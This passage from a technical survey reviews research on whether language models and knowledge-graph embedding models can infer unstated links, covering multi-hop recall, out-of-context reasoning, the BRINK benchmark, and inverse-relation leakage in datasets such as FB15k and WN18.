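### Real facts, from memory and from the prompt

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested how well existing open models combine real facts. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata. For example, "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts. They used 30 relations that have a single answer, and 200 chains of each length. For each model, they kept only chains whose facts it got right individually, so a missing fact could not explain a failure.

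The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model had to rely on memory. In the second, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains that used the same relations. In the third, the prompt gave the facts and the 16 other chains under real names, so the model could use both its memory and the prompt. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The table gives the range for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

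| Facts in the chain | Memory only | Prompt only, invented names | Prompt and memory, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% | not given |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% | 36–71% |

When the models had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy was already at most 12% with four facts. When the facts were in the prompt, all three models scored at least 94% with up to three facts, then got worse at different rates. Kimi scored 81% with four facts and 58% with five, by which point DeepSeek was no better than chance.

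Even the scores from memory may overstate how well models infer. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but non-neighbouring entities in the remaining chains could still occur together in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a stricter filter, which excludes questions whose starting entity and answer might have occurred together in training. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because the actress and the country often occur together, or because the country is a common answer.

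Models can also have trouble combining facts given in the prompt. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues gave 15 open models a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. The other twelve models, which had between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. This task is harder than following a chain because the model has to consider several neighbours and rule out points that are also directly linked to the first.

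*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a weaker result on what may be the simplest possible version of the task. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of those other people was born. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of text. Most stayed near chance, and only the largest transformers reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt mostly erased that advantage. All the models scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the year directly.

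The contrast with ImplicitHop's 100% is probably due to scale and to the further training that companies give their models after pretraining, but neither experiment separates their effects.

### What writing out the steps changes

A model that is allowed to write "Lena's parent is Ivo" before it answers can turn a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. According to Zhang and colleagues, this should help because Ivo's name becomes part of the input, so the next lookup starts from the bottom layer, as it did when the model learned where Ivo lives.

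The models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that could not combine two invented facts in one go did well when they could write out the steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) compares written steps with several methods for training models to reason without them. Its own method, Thinking States, roughly matched written steps on two versions of a two-hop test and beat the other methods by more than 20% on one version and 7% on the other. ImplicitHop's low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the same models can do when they are allowed to reason in writing.

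The strongest models are also improving quickly at answering without written steps. On one set of questions about real facts, designed so that guessing the most common answer scores below 5%, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on three-hop questions, and no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question accounts for part of the two newer models' scores. The numbers contain no information, but they give the model more tokens to compute over, and they raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60%.

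GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, goes further. In an informal test on 24 questions, it was never worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of questions is about a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The less directly the question identifies the capital, the more facts the model has to combine.

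| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| by name | 100% | 30% |
| as the last capital down a named river | 70% | 0% |
| the same, but naming only a city on the river | 62% | 4% |
| the same, but with that city given only as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the percentages are rough. The interface reported no hidden reasoning. Astra is a looped transformer, like the version of Zhang and colleagues' model that solved the two-hop problem. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence rather than the loop, but this comparison cannot show whether that is correct.

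### Vectors that encode distance

Some models can learn links between entities that never occur together in training, even over long chains. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, showed this with a star-shaped graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. They trained a transformer on two kinds of example:

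1. Given a node, name a neighbour. These examples covered every link in the graph.
2. Given the last node of a path, name the first node on the way there from the centre. These examples covered 75% of the paths.

The model then had to name the first node on each of the remaining paths. It had seen every link of these paths, but never the first and last nodes together. Working out the answer link by link would take up to ten steps, without any written reasoning. The model got up to 100% right, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Guessing among d paths would be right 1/d of the time.

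Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by contrasting two ways to store links. Let Φ(u) be the vector for entity u. In associative memory, the score for a link from u to v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix W works as a table of the stated links. In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u) · Φ(v), so the vectors have to reflect the shape of the graph.

Take a centre with two paths, A₁–A₂–A₃ and B₁–B₂–B₃. In the simple models that Noroozizadeh and colleagues analysed, the vectors line up with the graph's broadest patterns, which are certain eigenvectors of a matrix that records its links. For this graph, the broadest pattern gives the centre 0, the A nodes 0.43, 0.78 and 0.97, and the B nodes the same numbers with a minus sign. To find which path leads to A₃, the model can compare two products:

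A₃ · A₁ = 0.97 × 0.43 = 0.42

A₃ · B₁ = 0.97 × (−0.43) = −0.42

A₁ wins, although A₁ and A₃ never occurred together. A long chain of lookups has become a single comparison.

In the trained transformers too, the vectors for the first and last nodes of a path were closer to each other than to those of other paths. This held even for models trained only on single links, without any questions about paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not fully explain why. On tiny graphs, the geometric arrangement was no more compact than a lookup table and took about 100 training steps to form, while the lookup table took two. The researchers trace the arrangement to a bias in training towards the broadest patterns, which they could study closely only in a two-layer model.

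This is strong evidence that training can produce information that no single example contains. But the graph has only one kind of link, so the model only needs to know which nodes belong to the same path. As in the TransE experiments on artificial triangles, a model can do well using closeness, without any knowledge of relations.

On large graphs, the model failed unless its training examples included each link in both directions, an example of the reversal curse. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested only symbols, a few graph shapes, and small to mid-sized models trained from scratch, and warn that the result may not extend to ordinary language.

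They also found that models fail at the same task when the graph is in the prompt, even if the graph is tiny. ImplicitHop, by contrast, found that models combine facts from the prompt better than facts from memory. The results probably differ because the star graph stays the same throughout training, so the vectors have time to adapt to it. A graph in the prompt is new each time, and the Wikidata facts in ImplicitHop were scattered through a huge amount of other text.

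### Inferring what no document states

In the experiments so far, the link to be inferred follows from one or two stated facts, or from a path. A model may also have to infer something from many clues, none of which is enough alone. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out of context" means that the clues appear in the training data but not in the prompt.

In the best-known experiment in "Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024), researchers gave five real cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known city, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances so that no single statement would reveal the city. They then asked the trained models which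 country City 50337 is in, or what people eat there. The models did clearly better than a baseline that used the same answers with the code names shuffled. In graph terms, the models had inferred the unstated link (City 50337, same_as, Paris) and combined it with facts about Paris already stored in their weights.

The other four tasks asked models to infer the bias of a coin from single flips, a function from pairs of inputs and outputs, a mixture of two functions, and the values of hidden variables from sums. GPT-3.5 did better than the baselines on all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks both models attempted. But the models were unreliable and failed completely on some functions. GPT-3.5 did worse when it saw up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them, which suggests that the trained model did not work out the answer at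 test time from remembered examples. The comparison was not quite fair, because training used thousands of examples and the model was not allowed to reason in writing about those in the prompt.

Models can identify City 50337 but cannot combine two invented facts, possibly because thousands of statements involve the name "City 50337". Training can adjust the model's representation of that name until it resembles its representation of Paris, much as TransE moves an entity's vector to fit all of its triples. Training does not similarly reward a model for combining two unrelated facts.

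Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*. They added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the vectors for those tokens. In one task, they trained the vectors on v₁ < v₂, v₂ < v₃ and so on, then asked the model whether v₁ < v₄. The other tasks used equality or set inclusion.

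Trained on only the minimum facts needed, Llama and Mistral both averaged 45% correct. This was inconclusive because it was below random guessing but above the 39% expected from the mix of answers in training. When the training data also included contrasting examples, such as statements that v₃ is not smaller than v₁, Llama averaged 65% and Mistral 60%, against a baseline of 49%. The models were more accurate on pairs further apart in the order, although those need more steps. One would expect this if the vectors lay roughly along a line, making distant pairs easier to tell apart, but not if the models followed the chain link by link.

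In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can infer the best explanation for an observation. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier answers followed one of the patterns, and asked the model its name.

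GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but not the other two, and GPT-4o mini identified none. GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl after it had seen answers full of vowels. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but they could describe it from the examples in the conversation, without using any fact from training. In a second experiment, GPT-4o models were trained on answers with more and more vowel-initial words. Models that had already learned the descriptions adopted Axolotl's style more readily than models that had not.

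## Language models given an incomplete graph

Researchers also give language models a graph and have them either fill in missing triples or answer questions from triples that a program retrieves. In both cases, a link missing from the graph may still be in the model's training text, so a correct answer may come from memory rather than inference.

### Completing triples

To use a language model for link prediction, researchers usually fine-tune it, which means that they train an existing model further on one task:

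1. They write each stated triple as a prompt with one end missing, such as "Padrexol, treats, ?".
2. They add information from the graph around the known entity, as text or as vectors.
3. They adjust the model's weights, or a small set of extra weights, so that the correct name becomes more probable.
4. At test time, the model writes a name or picks one from a list of candidates that another model has drawn up.

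*Beyond Prefixes* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called GMT. It feeds graph information into the language model's upper layers, whereas earlier systems mostly placed vectors from the graph in front of the prompt. GPT-4o first writes a definition of every relation, and a smaller model turns the definitions into vectors. A network then updates the vector of each triple around the known entity, using the eight neighbouring triples whose relations are closest in meaning. It compresses the results into 32 vectors, the "graph memory". Each token of the prompt can draw on these vectors in the last eight layers of the language model, Alpaca-7B. Training adjusts only the added parts, not Alpaca's own weights.

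The neighbourhood matters because the same relation can mean different things. Aspirin treats an illness by relieving symptoms, whereas oseltamivir attacks the virus.

GMT reached an MRR of 0.488 on FB15k-237 and 0.621 on WN18RR. In the same comparison, the best scores from methods without a language model were 0.417 and 0.565. GMT's lead could come from its design, from what the names mean, or from facts that Alpaca memorised.

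Researchers asked language models whether given triples were true, when half of them were. Alpaca without fine-tuning was right 51 to 56% of the time on three datasets. On two of them, it accepted nearly every triple, including at least 97% of the true ones. KG-LLaMA, a related model fine-tuned on triples, was right 75 to 86% of the time. This difference seems to count against the idea that the models answer from memory. But fine-tuning may partly teach a model to use facts it already holds, so Alpaca's poor result does not show that it lacked those facts.

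Other systems use the language model only to check candidates. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) first groups entities that share a relation and a tail. If two drugs inhibit the same virus, it copies each drug's other triples to the other drug and treats the results as candidates. In the small example graph, this would produce (Zelorine, treats, Harsen disease) from Padrexol's triple. An embedding model then removes the implausible candidates, and a language model judges the rest.

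OMNIA uses no text from outside the graph, but its language model was trained on such text. One example in the OMNIA paper is (chloroquine, treats, SARS-CoV-2), a triple missing from a graph about COVID-19. Ieng and colleagues count it as valid because the source text reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved emergency use. The FDA withdrew that authorisation in June 2020, after trial data showed no benefit. A language model may have seen reports of both the approval and the withdrawal in training, and its judgement could depend on them more than on the graph.

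### Answering questions from retrieved triples

The other set-up starts from a question in ordinary language, such as "Where does Lena live?":

1. A program finds the entity that the question is about, here Lena.
2. It retrieves triples near that entity, or the language model chooses which links to follow.
3. The program puts the retrieved triples into the prompt.
4. The model answers, or requests more triples if these are not enough.

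Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the graph lacks Lena's address, the program has to retrieve the triples about Ivo, and the model has to judge that a child probably lives with a parent.

An embedding model can help fill such gaps. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, describe XoG, in which the embedding model ComplEx proposes likely entities for each step and a language model picks those that fit the question. They tested it on WebQSP, a set of questions about Freebase, after randomly deleting 40% of the triples on the paths to the answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as its language model, XoG answered 77.6% of the questions correctly. It answered 62.0% without ComplEx's proposals and 69.8% when it always took ComplEx's top candidate, so both parts contribute. The language model can only choose from the list it receives, and in a separate test its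 accuracy fell roughly in step with how often the list contained the right entity.

### Asking without the graph

Deleting a triple from Freebase does not remove the fact from a language model's weights. The facts in public graphs are largely about people, films and places that also appear in Wikipedia, a common source of training text. The simplest control for this is to ask the same questions without any graph. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WebQSP and on CWQ, a harder set whose questions need more steps. The graph lacks 40% of the relevant triples in every case. ToG is an older system in which the language model follows the graph's links but has no way to fill gaps.

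| Language model | WebQSP, no graph | WebQSP, ToG | WebQSP, XoG | CWQ, no graph | CWQ, ToG | CWQ, XoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.0 | 63.4 | 77.6 | 54.1 | 37.9 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 83.5 | 55.5 | 56.1 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 62.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

El Khatib and Difallah argue that XoG's gains do not come mainly from memorised facts, because the language models score well below XoG without a graph. That is reasonable for GPT-4, where XoG adds 7 to 9 points. But XoG adds only 1.6 points on each test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 1.9 on CWQ with GPT-5.5. In those cases, the language model could have produced most of the correct answers without a graph. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored much worse with ToG than without a graph.

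This control also underestimates how much the model has memorised, because a model that cannot recall an answer unaided may still recognise it among the candidates the graph supplies. Some of the points XoG adds may therefore come from memorised links.

Random deletion can also remove every path to an answer, and then a model can find it only through memory or luck. How far accuracy falls depends on which triples are missing. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and deleted different kinds of evidence. Accuracy fell most when they removed triples close to the answer. Removing triples around the entity in the question often made no difference and sometimes helped. The average drop in accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that reasons badly from one that has lost the only useful evidence.

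### How BRINK hides an answer but keeps a path to it

BRINK, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built with AMIE 3's rules, guarantees that a path remains. They constructed it as follows:

1. They ran AMIE 3 on three graphs: Family, a small artificial graph of relatives; FB15k-237; and Wikidata5m, which has about 20 million triples. This produced 145, 1,066 and 235 rules respectively.
2. For each rule they took up to 30 cases in which the graph stated both the conditions and the conclusion.
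3. They deleted the conclusion and kept the conditions. They did not delete any triple that another chosen case needed as a condition.
4. GPT-4 turned each deleted triple into a question about one of its two entities, which they picked at random.
5. They discarded some questions with very common answers, so that a system could not do well by always naming the same entity.
6. They collected all the correct answers to each question from the complete graph.
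7. They replaced the entities' names with random numbers, so that Barack Obama might become 39. The relations kept their names.

One Family question, for example, asks who 139's brother is. The deleted triple lists 205 as a brother. In the remaining triples, 139 is the father of 14 and 205 is an uncle of 14, which, by a mined rule, implies that 205 is 139's brother. This inference is not certain, because 205 could be the brother of 14's mother. The graph also still lists three other brothers of 139.

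Because of such remaining answers, a system can get a question partly right without inferring anything. Zhou and colleagues therefore use two measures. Hits@Any is the share of questions for which the system gives at least one correct answer. The hard hits rate is the share of those questions for which it gives the deleted answer.

The results for GoG, a system that asks the language model to supply missing facts from its own memory, show why both measures are necessary. On Family, removing the triples barely changed GoG's Hits@Any, which went from 0.60 to 0.58, but its hard hits rate fell from 0.96 to 0.28. The product of the two measures is the share of all questions for which GoG found the deleted answer. Between the complete and incomplete graphs, that share fell from about 58% to about 16% on Family and from about 26% to 5% on FB15k-237. Memory could not help much here, since the entities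 were represented by numbers.

### Results for six systems

The main test covered six other systems. Three of them train on BRINK's questions:

- RoG fine-tunes a language model to propose chains of relations, then retrieves the matching paths.
- GNN-RAG uses a graph neural network to choose candidate answers and gives the language model the shortest paths to them.
- G-Retriever selects part of the graph by how similar its text is to the question.

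ToG, PoG and StructGPT use GPT-3.5-Turbo without further training. PoG splits the question into parts and revises its search when it gets stuck. StructGPT gives the language model a fixed set of operations for reading the graph.

When random numbers replaced the names, the hard hits rate fell for every system on all three graphs, including Family, where the rules are simple. It fell less for RoG and GNN-RAG than for the untrained systems. G-Retriever scored low whether or not the triples were present.

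The table gives the F1 scores that El Khatib and Difallah list for Wikidata5m with real names. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the system finds.

| System | Trained on BRINK's questions | Complete graph | Incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG and GNN-RAG | yes | 0.78–0.79 | 0.62–0.68 |
| G-Retriever | yes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| StructGPT | no | 0.81 | 0.40 |
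| PoG | no | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| ToG | no | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| XoG | no | 0.71 | 0.52 |

StructGPT scored highest with the complete graph but lost half of that score when the graph was incomplete. XoG kept much more of its score. Both rely on the same knowledge memorized by GPT-3.5-Turbo, so XoG's embedding model must account for most of the difference.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on an incomplete graph teaches RoG and GNN-RAG to use indirect paths. Training may also have helped these systems learn the particular rules that BRINK uses, because the test questions come from the same mined rules as the training questions. On symmetric relations, which need almost no reasoning, the untrained PoG did better than RoG on the incomplete graph. This suggests that RoG had learned specific patterns more than a general skill.

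Some test answers may have been in the training questions. Zhou and colleagues removed 1,830 triples from Family but wrote 2,165 questions, so some deleted triples must have produced more than one question. They then split the questions at random, so a system could have trained on one question about a deleted triple and been tested on another about the same triple. Wikidata5m also has more questions than deleted triples, 34,651 against 32,101.

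In about 70% of the failures, the system had not retrieved any path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it had retrieved one and still answered wrongly. When Zhou and colleagues put the right path and the right rule into the prompt, GPT-4o found the answer for 90 to 94% of the questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo for 84 to 88%.

Real names raised F1 for all six systems. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the language models rely on memorised facts. However, names also helped when the graph was complete and contained the answer. Memory may contribute then too, but names also make triples easier to find and interpret. Freebase's own codes, such as /m/02mjmr for Barack Obama, worked no better than random numbers, so the language models either had not learned what the codes stood for or could not use that knowledge.

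### Whether the hidden answers can be inferred

BRINK's method guarantees that a path remains, but that path is not always enough to establish the answer. Zhou and colleagues accepted rules with a confidence of at least 0.3 and a PCA confidence above 0.4. When a rule with a confidence of 0.3 applies, its conclusion is missing from the complete graph seven times out of ten. BRINK's questions cover only the cases where the graph contained the conclusion, so the expected answer is true, but a system that treats the rule as unreliable and looks for better evidence will lose points. Zhou and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and chose 0.3 because higher values left too many questions about the same few relations.

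The test with the path and rule in the prompt does not remove this doubt, because it shows only that a language model can apply a rule it is given, without testing whether the rule is reliable. In one Wikidata5m question, the answer is that the Lumia 610 phone belongs to the series "Nokia Rise", because the Lumia 620 came after it and belongs to that series. Successive phones often share a series, but a new phone can also start a new series.

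A question about New York shows another difficulty. It asks for the source of the estimated number of mortgages in New York City. The expected answer is the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, and the supporting path runs through Manhattan:

(New York City, contains, Manhattan) ∧ (Manhattan, source, Housing Department) ⇒ (New York City, source, Housing Department)

The system retrieved an unrelated path and answered "Pace University". Zhou and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to retrieve the correct path. But even finding that path would be weak evidence of reasoning, because a city's figures need not come from the same source as a borough's. The rule probably works because a national housing department supplies these figures for most American places in the graph. If so, "the Housing Department" is a good guess for any city, and a system could make it without looking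 at Manhattan. Removing some questions with common answers limits this shortcut but does not test for it in a particular question.

Another of their examples needs no inference. The question is who Ian Holm's spouse is, and the deleted triple is (Penelope Wilton, spouse, Ian Holm), but the remaining triple (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton) states the answer. The system retrieved that triple and still answered "Marriage". The answer can remain in the graph like this whenever a symmetric rule supplies the deleted triple and GPT-4 writes the question about its tail. This probably affects few questions, since only 27 of the 1,066 rules for FB15k-237 and 19 of the 235 for Wikidata5m are symmetric.

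BRINK therefore mixes questions whose answers follow from the remaining triples, questions whose answers the triples only make likely, and a few whose answers the triples state directly. A low score is good evidence that a system does not find indirect paths, but weaker evidence that it cannot reason, because an answer that differs from the expected one may sometimes be just as reasonable.

### Random numbers and invented names

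BRINK replaces entity names with random numbers, which prevents a model from directly looking up facts about a named entity. It also makes an entity hard to recognise from its surroundings, because its neighbours are numbers too. But the replacement also removes legitimate meaning. For example, a model that sees only numbers cannot use the name Pace University to tell that a university is an unlikely source of national mortgage figures. Systems that search by text similarity lose most of the information they rely on. A low score under this control may therefore underestimate how well a system would infer links in a graph with readable names.

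Invented names avoid part of this problem. "Harsen disease" is recognisably a disease, although no training text contains it. In ImplicitHop's tests, models did much worse on long chains with invented names than with real ones. Memory probably explains much of the gap, but familiar names may also be easier to keep apart. Invented names also prevent models from using helpful background knowledge, such as what kind of protein KR9 is. If researchers rename only some entities, a model may identify them from the rest.

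In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested how well language models can link facts about a person or company that isn't named. They described one from Wikipedia, then asked which of several other facts belonged to the same one. They removed pronouns and took the wrong options from people of the same gender and era, so that elimination would not help. For comparison, they also asked the questions with the name included.

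Accuracy fell when the name was missing. The drop was largest for little-known entertainers, at 20.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For well-known entertainers, Claude was still right 98.5% of the time without the name. In its reasoning, it could work out the name from the description and then recall the other fact. When Maharjan and Liu told another model, Qwen3-8B, not to mention the name in its reasoning, its accuracy on 50 questions it had answered correctly fell to 63%.

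Hiding a famous name is therefore a weak control unless the rest of the description is also unrecognisable. ShadowBench's descriptions retain identifying details, such as product names, that BRINK replaces with numbers. Making a model forget an entity also works poorly. After three methods of erasing facts about Elon Musk, Qwen3-8B still wrote his name in its reasoning for about 90% of the questions that left it out, although it had become worse at answering direct questions about him.

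### Facts from after the training cut-off

Another approach is to use facts that did not exist when the model was trained. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2025 cannot have memorised who joined a football club in May 2026. Researchers can therefore keep real names and their meaning.

Amalvy and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Known Facts*, built a dataset called YAGO 2026 on this principle, but its 4,200 facts are forecasts, not records of real events. They extracted dated facts from the graph YAGO 4.5 and ran a program that learns rules about how facts follow one another in time. For each new fact, the program:

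1. picked a relation, choosing common relations more often;
2. picked four entities that could be its head;
3. predicted tails for all four, for a date in 2026;
4. discarded predictions that broke the graph's rules about types, such as one that gave the city of Taipei a doctoral advisor;
5. kept the prediction with the highest confidence.

A language model then wrote a short text about each fact, and another system tried to extract the facts from the texts. This system did worse than it had on known facts. Amalvy and Huang think this is because models had seen the older facts in training. The comparison supports their view but does not isolate the cause, since the forecasts may also have produced stranger combinations that are harder to extract.

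The task tests reading, and its dataset would be a poor test of link prediction. Nobody has checked whether the forecasts came true, and Amalvy and Huang only require them to be plausible. The program keeps its most confident forecast, so the facts in the dataset are those that rules about the past predict best. A model could guess many of them from memorised history.

Real events after the training cut-off would be a better test, but they cover only relations that change, such as jobs and team membership, and not fixed ones such as birthplace. Some events are also foreseeable because somebody announced them beforehand, and the test doesn't work for models trained on later text.

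### Language models trained without names

A more drastic control prevents the model from learning facts about named entities. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names in their training text with labels such as PERSON184. A label stands for the same name throughout a document, so the text remains coherent, but its meaning does not carry over to other documents. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text had names. The models had up to three billion parameters and were trained on up to 20 billion tokens.

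The nameless models scored close to chance on factual questions without supporting text, but they did better than their ordinary counterparts when given a passage that contained the answer. In one pair, accuracy on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, was 56.7% for the nameless model and 49.8% for the ordinary one. On the trivia set TriviaQA, with Wikipedia passages supplied by a search program, the scores were 63.4% and 52.8%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on the evidence they receive. The labels may also make the task easier, because the answer to a "who" question must be one of the few PERSON labels in the passage.

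The control is imperfect because the program that finds names missed 10 to 13% of the mentions, and a sentence can identify somebody without naming them, as "the 44th president" does. Cohen and colleagues also kept dates and numbers, which give further clues. General regularities survive too, which is an advantage here because a model can still learn that children tend to live with their parents without learning where anybody lives.

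The drawback is that the model has no background knowledge of named entities. It cannot use the fact that oseltamivir attacks the influenza virus unless the graph or the prompt states it, so a low score would not show how well an ordinary language model could infer the same link. The models are also far smaller than those in commercial use, and Cohen and colleagues tested them on passages of text, not graphs. Running such a pair of models on BRINK would show how much of the gain from real names depends on memorized facts.

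## Redundant and predictable links in test sets

Test answers can reach an embedding model through the training set, even if the model trains only on the benchmark's own triples, without encyclopedia text or pretraining graphs that could overlap with the test set. Graphs often express one fact in several triples. Most benchmarks split a graph's triples at random, which puts some of these triples in the training set and others in the test set.

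### How a random split gives answers away

A test triple such as (Ivo, parent_of, Lena) leaks if its inverse, (Lena, child_of, Ivo), is in the training set. If a graph states every family tie in both directions and a random split puts 90% of the triples in training, about 90% of the test triples about families leak this way.

Akrami and colleagues found that several kinds of relation give answers away like this:

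- Inverse relations, such as parent_of and child_of, state the same fact from opposite ends. A symmetric relation such as married_to is its own inverse.
- Duplicate relations join nearly the same pairs of entities under two names. Akrami and colleagues count two relations as duplicates if the pairs they share make up more than 80% of each. FB15k has one relation for a footballer's position over his career and another for his position in a team. The shared pairs make up 87% of the first and 97% of the second.
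- All-pairs relations, usually called Cartesian product relations, join every possible head to every possible tail. The test is to divide the number of stated triples by the number of heads times the number of tails. A relation with 50 heads, 12 tails and 500 triples scores 500/600, or 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.8.

In FB15k, 142 of the 1,345 relations are all-pairs relations. One of them links every city to every month, because every city has a climate in every month. Freebase records that Tokyo's average low in January is 34 °F by linking Tokyo, January and the number to an extra node. FB15k simplifies this by removing the node and linking Tokyo directly to January. The temperature would have been worth predicting, but the benchmark instead tests whether a model can predict that Tokyo has a climate in January.

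### FB15k, WN18 and a model with one rule

Bordes and colleagues introduced FB15k and WN18 in 2013, and for years almost every new embedding model was tested on them. In 2015, Toutanova and Chen pointed out that both contain inverse relations, which they reported affect 81% of triples in FB15k and 94% in WN18. Akrami and colleagues later used Freebase's record of which relations are reverses of each other, and counted only test triples whose reverse is in the training set. They found 41,529 such triples among the 59,071 in FB15k's test set (70.3%) and 4,658 among the 5,000 in WN18's (93%).

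Researchers went on using both datasets after 2015, perhaps because nobody had measured how much the inverses mattered. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, measured it with a model that can do nothing except reverse triples:

1. For each pair of relations, it counts how often (x, r₁, y) occurs in the training set together with (y, r₂, x).
2. It treats the two as inverses if this happens often enough. The threshold is 0.99 minus the share of triples that the split held back. FB15k held back 18.4%, so the threshold is 0.806.
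3. For a test triple, it looks for a reversed copy and puts the matching entities at the top of the ranking. If there is no copy, it assigns a random rank.

On WN18 the inverse model had an MRR of 0.963. The best embedding model in the comparison, with 0.943, was ConvE, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in the same paper. On FB15k the inverse model had 0.660 and ConvE 0.657, though another embedding model reached 0.725. The inverse model's Hits@1 and Hits@10 on FB15k were almost identical, at 65.8% and 66.0%, because it either finds a reversed copy or guesses. Akrami and colleagues built a similar model and got a Hits@1 of 71.6% on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18. The best embedding models in their tests got 73.8% and 94.6%.

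Toutanova and Chen had already made a cleaned version of FB15k, called FB15k-237. They kept the 401 most frequent relations, then kept only one relation from each redundant pair, which left 237. Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR in a similar way, cutting WN18 from 18 relations to 11. The inverse model's MRR fell to 0.010 on FB15k-237 and 0.35 on WN18RR.

Dettmers and colleagues also recommended YAGO3-10, because the inverse model scored only 0.01 there. But that model uses only reversed triples, and YAGO3-10 leaks test answers through duplicates. Its two largest relations, isAffiliatedTo and playsFor, make up 65% of the training triples and mostly join the same players to the same clubs. Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples had a duplicate in the training set. They removed playsFor and the redundant symmetric triples to make YAGO3-10-DR.

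The table gives the MRR of four embedding models that Akrami and colleagues trained on both versions of each dataset. TuckER is related to RESCAL but shares one set of weights among all relations.

| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 | YAGO3-10-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 0.224 | 0.504 | 0.190 |
| ConvE | 0.698 | 0.305 | 0.945 | 0.429 | 0.542 | 0.204 |
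| RotatE | 0.791 | 0.337 | 0.950 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.214 |
| TuckER | 0.790 | 0.355 | 0.950 | 0.451 | 0.496 | 0.207 |

Every model's score fell sharply, and much of the apparent progress since TransE disappeared. TuckER leads TransE by 0.40 on FB15k but by only 0.07 on FB15k-237. The YAGO3-10 scores in the earlier comparison of AnyBURL with ComplEx and RotatE also come from the version with the duplicates, so they are weak evidence of how well those methods would do without the duplicates.

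The size of the drop does not measure the leak exactly, because the cleaned datasets also have different test triples, and the remaining ones may be harder. For more direct evidence, Akrami and colleagues took the FB15k test triples that newer models ranked better than TransE did and counted how many had a reverse or duplicate in training. When they compared reciprocal ranks, the share was 78 to 86%, which is not far above the 70 to 78% among all test triples. Their figures for Hits@1, 91 to 95%, are better evidence that the newer models gained mainly on redundant triples.

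### What the cleaned datasets still contain

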